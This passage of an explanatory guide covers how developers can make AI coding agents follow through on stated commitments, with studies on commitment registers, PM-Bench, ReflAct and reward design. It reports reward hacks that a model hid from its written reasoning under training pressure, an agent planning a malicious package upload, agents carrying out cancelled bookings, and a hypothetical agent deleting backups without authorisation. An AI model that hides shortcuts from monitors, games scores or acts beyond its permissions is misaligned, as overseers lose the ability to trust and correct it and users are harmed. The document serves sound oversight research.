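2. **Remind the agent when the trigger occurs.** The scaffold puts the item into the model's next input.
3. **Check the list before the turn ends.** If the agent tries to finish while items are open, the scaffold returns them to it.
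4. **Close each item.** The agent must do it, drop it with a reason, or pass it to a person.

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to make a function accept dates with the day first. The agent makes four commitments along the way. To show what the final check adds, suppose that the scaffold gives no reminders before it:

| Commitment | Trigger | When the agent first tries to finish | Final outcome |
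|---|---|---|---|
| "I'll run the full test suite." | After the last edit | Done | Reopened, then done again |
| "I should check whether the billing report uses this function." | Before finishing | Open | Done |
| "I'll add a test for two-digit years." | After the fix | Open | Dropped with a reason |
| "I should correct the wrong dates in the live database." | After the fix | Open | Passed to the user |

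Without the register, the agent would have handed over its work with three commitments silently dropped. Instead, the scaffold returns the three open items to the agent, which searches the code, finds that the billing report still expects the month first, and fixes the report. That edit reopens the first commitment, because the tests have not run since. The scaffold can detect this only if it checks each item against the log instead of relying on the agent's claim that the item is done.

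The agent then learns that the input form rejects two-digit years, so it drops the extra test and writes down why. As with any other change of plan, the reason should point to something the agent learned after it made the commitment. The agent has no permission to change live data, so in its final message it tells the user that the stored dates are still wrong and asks what to do. A developer can also give GPT-6.2 a tool for asking such questions during the task, so that it can keep working on anything that does not depend on the answer.

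The scaffold needs a limit on how many times it returns an open item, or an agent that cannot close the item will never finish. After two attempts, for example, the scaffold could list the remaining items for the user, who would then know that the agent had not acted on them.

A register is most useful when the agent loses track of its commitments. It helps less when the agent is hasty, because it can mark every item "not needed", or when the agent conceals its failures, because it can avoid recording them. A second model could search the transcript for unrecorded commitments, but it might invent some, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did when it read coding sessions. Invented commitments are a bigger problem in a register than in an audit, where they only distort a count, because the agent may carry them out.

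### Remembering delayed tasks

Prospective memory is psychologists' term for remembering to do something later. *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (Bei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests a system called PRO-MEMORY that resembles a commitment register. For each pending intention, it stores the objective, any condition for acting, whether to act once or repeatedly, and links to the observations behind the intention.

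In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to share some slides after they are approved. A later discussion about revising the slides is relevant but isn't an approval. At every step, the system selects up to eight pending intentions and has a language model judge each one. The model can decide to act, wait, look up a missing fact, or mark the intention as satisfied or withdrawn. A final review can block an action that the evidence doesn't support. Once the agent has taken a one-time action, the system removes the intention so the agent doesn't repeat the action.

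The researchers tested the system on PM-Bench, a simulation of seven days with 80 decision steps. The agent receives tasks to do later, some of which the simulation cancels or reschedules, and must choose the right actions from a menu when they fall due. Some cues appear only if the agent thinks to check a source such as the clock. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the agent, the results were:

| Memory system | Done on time | Missed | False alarms per 100 steps |
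|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.2% | 56.8% | 22.5 |
| Search of past observations | 60.5% | 38.3% | 21.3 |
| RWM (a second agent gives reminders) | 64.2% | 32.1% | 8.8 |
| PRO-MEMORY | 70.4% | 24.7% | 10.0 |

The agent did the remaining tasks late. PRO-MEMORY more than halved the share of missed tasks and also reduced false alarms, so the agent was not just doing more of everything. But RWM achieved much of the same improvement. The percentages imply 81 tasks, so the agent did five more tasks on time with PRO-MEMORY than with RWM.

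Part of that lead may come from an evaluator's feedback, which PRO-MEMORY learned from after each simulated day and the other systems did not receive. In repeated runs with three models, PRO-MEMORY beat the best rival by an average of 3.90 points with the feedback and 1.94 without it, on a 100-point scale (F1) that penalises both missed and wrong actions.

The researchers also removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. Discarding every pending intention whenever a new event arrived lowered the score by only about two points, a surprisingly small drop for a system built to remember intentions. With Claude Haiku 4.5, replacing the evidence linked to each intention with the most recent evidence lowered the score by 8.45 points and more than doubled the false alarms. Checking whether an action is due may therefore matter more than keeping a list of intentions. The smaller differences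 could be due to chance, since a single task is worth about a point.

The study supports a register only indirectly, because its agents had to remember tasks the simulation gave them, such as calling an insurance desk at a set time. A coding agent's own conclusions are often vaguer, and some are wrong.

### Reflecting before each action

A simpler approach is to change what the agent thinks about before it acts. Many agents use a method called ReAct, in which the model writes a thought about its next action and then acts. *ReflAct* (Kim, Rhee and colleagues, 2025) instead instructs the model to reflect first on the agent's state in relation to the task goal.

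In one household task, an agent had to find a bar of soap. It took a soap bottle from a cabinet, put it back, and then tried to go to the same cabinet. It was already there, so nothing happened, and it tried again. With the new instruction, the agent wrote that it was at the first cabinet, was holding nothing and had not found the soap. It then went to the second cabinet.

On 134 such tasks, the change raised GPT-4o's success rate from 85.1% to 93.3% and raised the rate for Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, from 29.1% to 60.5%. The gains were much smaller on simulated science tasks, where GPT-4o's rate rose from 55.9% to 57.8% and GPT-4o-mini's did not improve. The researchers also rewrote the worked example in the prompt to match the new instruction, so the one sentence may not explain the whole effect.

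These results measure success at the task, not whether agents did what they said they would. The agent in the soap example acted on its conclusion, which was wrong because it had lost track of where it was. ReflAct might still help an agent that forgets a step the task requires. It is less likely to help with an optional check. An agent whose goal is to repair a function can correctly reflect that it has done so and never think of running the tests. A developer could instead have the agent reflect, before it finishes, on anything it said it would do and has not done.

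The placement of this reflection probably matters. Kim and colleagues found that a thought written just before an action strongly affects the choice, even if it is irrelevant. In a task that involved heating an apple, inserting "I ate a hotdog this morning" made inappropriate actions more likely. This supports reminding the agent when an action is due and keeping wrong or outdated items out of the reminder.

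### The risk of doing too much

An agent that has to carry out every conclusion may do things that nobody authorised. If it writes "I should delete the old backups to free some space" and the scaffold keeps returning that item, the register pushes it towards a harmful action. Writing down an action does not give the agent permission to take it. The register should check whether the agent is authorised to act when the action is due, and accept "passed to a person" as a complete answer. OpenAI's exception for irreversible and destructive actions serves the same purpose.

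An agent also has to be able to abandon a bad plan. Claude Mythos 5 planned the upload of its malicious package before carrying it out, and a register that rewarded completion would have encouraged it to go ahead. Agents also have to drop cancelled requests. Some agents in the promise study made bookings that the requester had already cancelled. In one PM-Bench case, PRO-MEMORY dropped a planned phone call after it was cancelled, while a rival memory system later proposed the call again.

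Even harmless actions can be unwelcome. Bei and colleagues also tested whether agents offered help at the right moments while people wrote or programmed. A small language model judged each offer and each decision to stay silent. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, PRO-MEMORY reduced the share of missed opportunities from 88.4% to 6.3%, but the judge rejected 39.2% of its offers. Overall accuracy rose only from 67.0% to 68.2%, because the agent missed far fewer opportunities but made many more unwanted offers.

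These systems also take more computing. PRO-MEMORY used 1.61 million tokens to complete PM-Bench with Sonnet, although RWM used 28% more. Some simpler memory systems used fewer tokens but scored much lower. For a short task, running the tests automatically would take less computing than maintaining a register so that the agent remembers them.

### Penalising what an agent writes

A developer might also train an agent to keep its commitments by rewarding it when its actions match its words. The agent can then earn more reward either by running the tests or by no longer writing that it should run them.

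Google found a related effect by accident. In October 2026, Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts had also applied to a model's written reasoning. The shortcuts were reward hacks, which satisfy the grader without properly doing the task. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives these results:

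- Words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning.
- Features of the solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common.
- The share of reward hacks that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

The 61% is easy to misread as a fall in the number of shortcuts. Suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the start of training and the 26% rise is in their number. At the start, it would have mentioned 888 and taken 112 silently. By the end, it would have mentioned about 801 of 1,260 and taken about 459 silently. Someone who counted only the mentioned shortcuts would have seen an apparent improvement, a fall of about 10%, even though the model was taking more shortcuts overall and about four times as many silently.

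This was a small run that did not contribute to any released model. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning text caused the decline. Google cites the result as an example of why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning. The effect may also depend on the model. Cheng (2026) points out in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that Gemini models are unusually good at controlling what they write in their reasoning.

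Google's run did not test follow-through, but scoring an agent on kept commitments would put similar pressure on its written reasoning. If the agent stopped writing "I should run the tests," an auditor would find no gap between its judgment and its actions, and would have less evidence of what it had considered. It is safer to reward the action and an honest report, and to leave the agent's reasoning out of the reward.

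Developers can expose an agent's written reasoning to the reward calculation without noticing. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes an error that did this in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview and also affected two earlier models. Redwood Research suggests editing only the reasoning in a sample of episodes and checking whether the reward changes. It also suggests reading 100 random inputs to the reward calculation. A sample of that size would miss an error affecting 8% of episodes less than once in a thousand attempts, but it would usually miss an earlier error at Anthropic that affected fewer than 0.01%.

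### Measuring whether a remedy worked

To find out whether a remedy worked, a developer has to count what the agent did and what it told the user, across all the tasks that called for the action. Counting only the tasks in which the agent stated a commitment can give the opposite result. Suppose a developer introduces a follow-through score and tests the agent before and after on 100 tasks that all require a test run:

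| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Agent wrote that it should run the tests | 80 | 40 |
| Wrote this and ran them | 50 | 38 |
| **Follow-through** | **62.5%** | **95%** |
| Ran the tests, whether or not it said it should | 60 | 50 |
| Skipped them and told the user | 10 | 10 |
| Skipped them and did not tell the user | 30 | 40 |

Follow-through rises from 62.5% to 95%, but only because the agent states fewer commitments. It runs the tests less often and leaves more users uninformed. The developer can avoid mistaking the higher score for better behavior by deciding in advance which actions each task requires and counting those actions in the log.

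Like any test of follow-through, the comparison should include tasks where the agent is right to drop the action, ask for permission or stop. The developer should also check that the actions serve their purpose, because an agent could satisfy a register by running one trivial test.

Small trials can mislead. If a remedy actually raises how often the agent runs the tests from 60% to 70% of tasks, the developer needs about 350 runs each with and without it for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. Both sets of runs should use the same tasks, model and scaffold, so that the developer does not mistake the effect of an unrelated software fix for that of the remedy.
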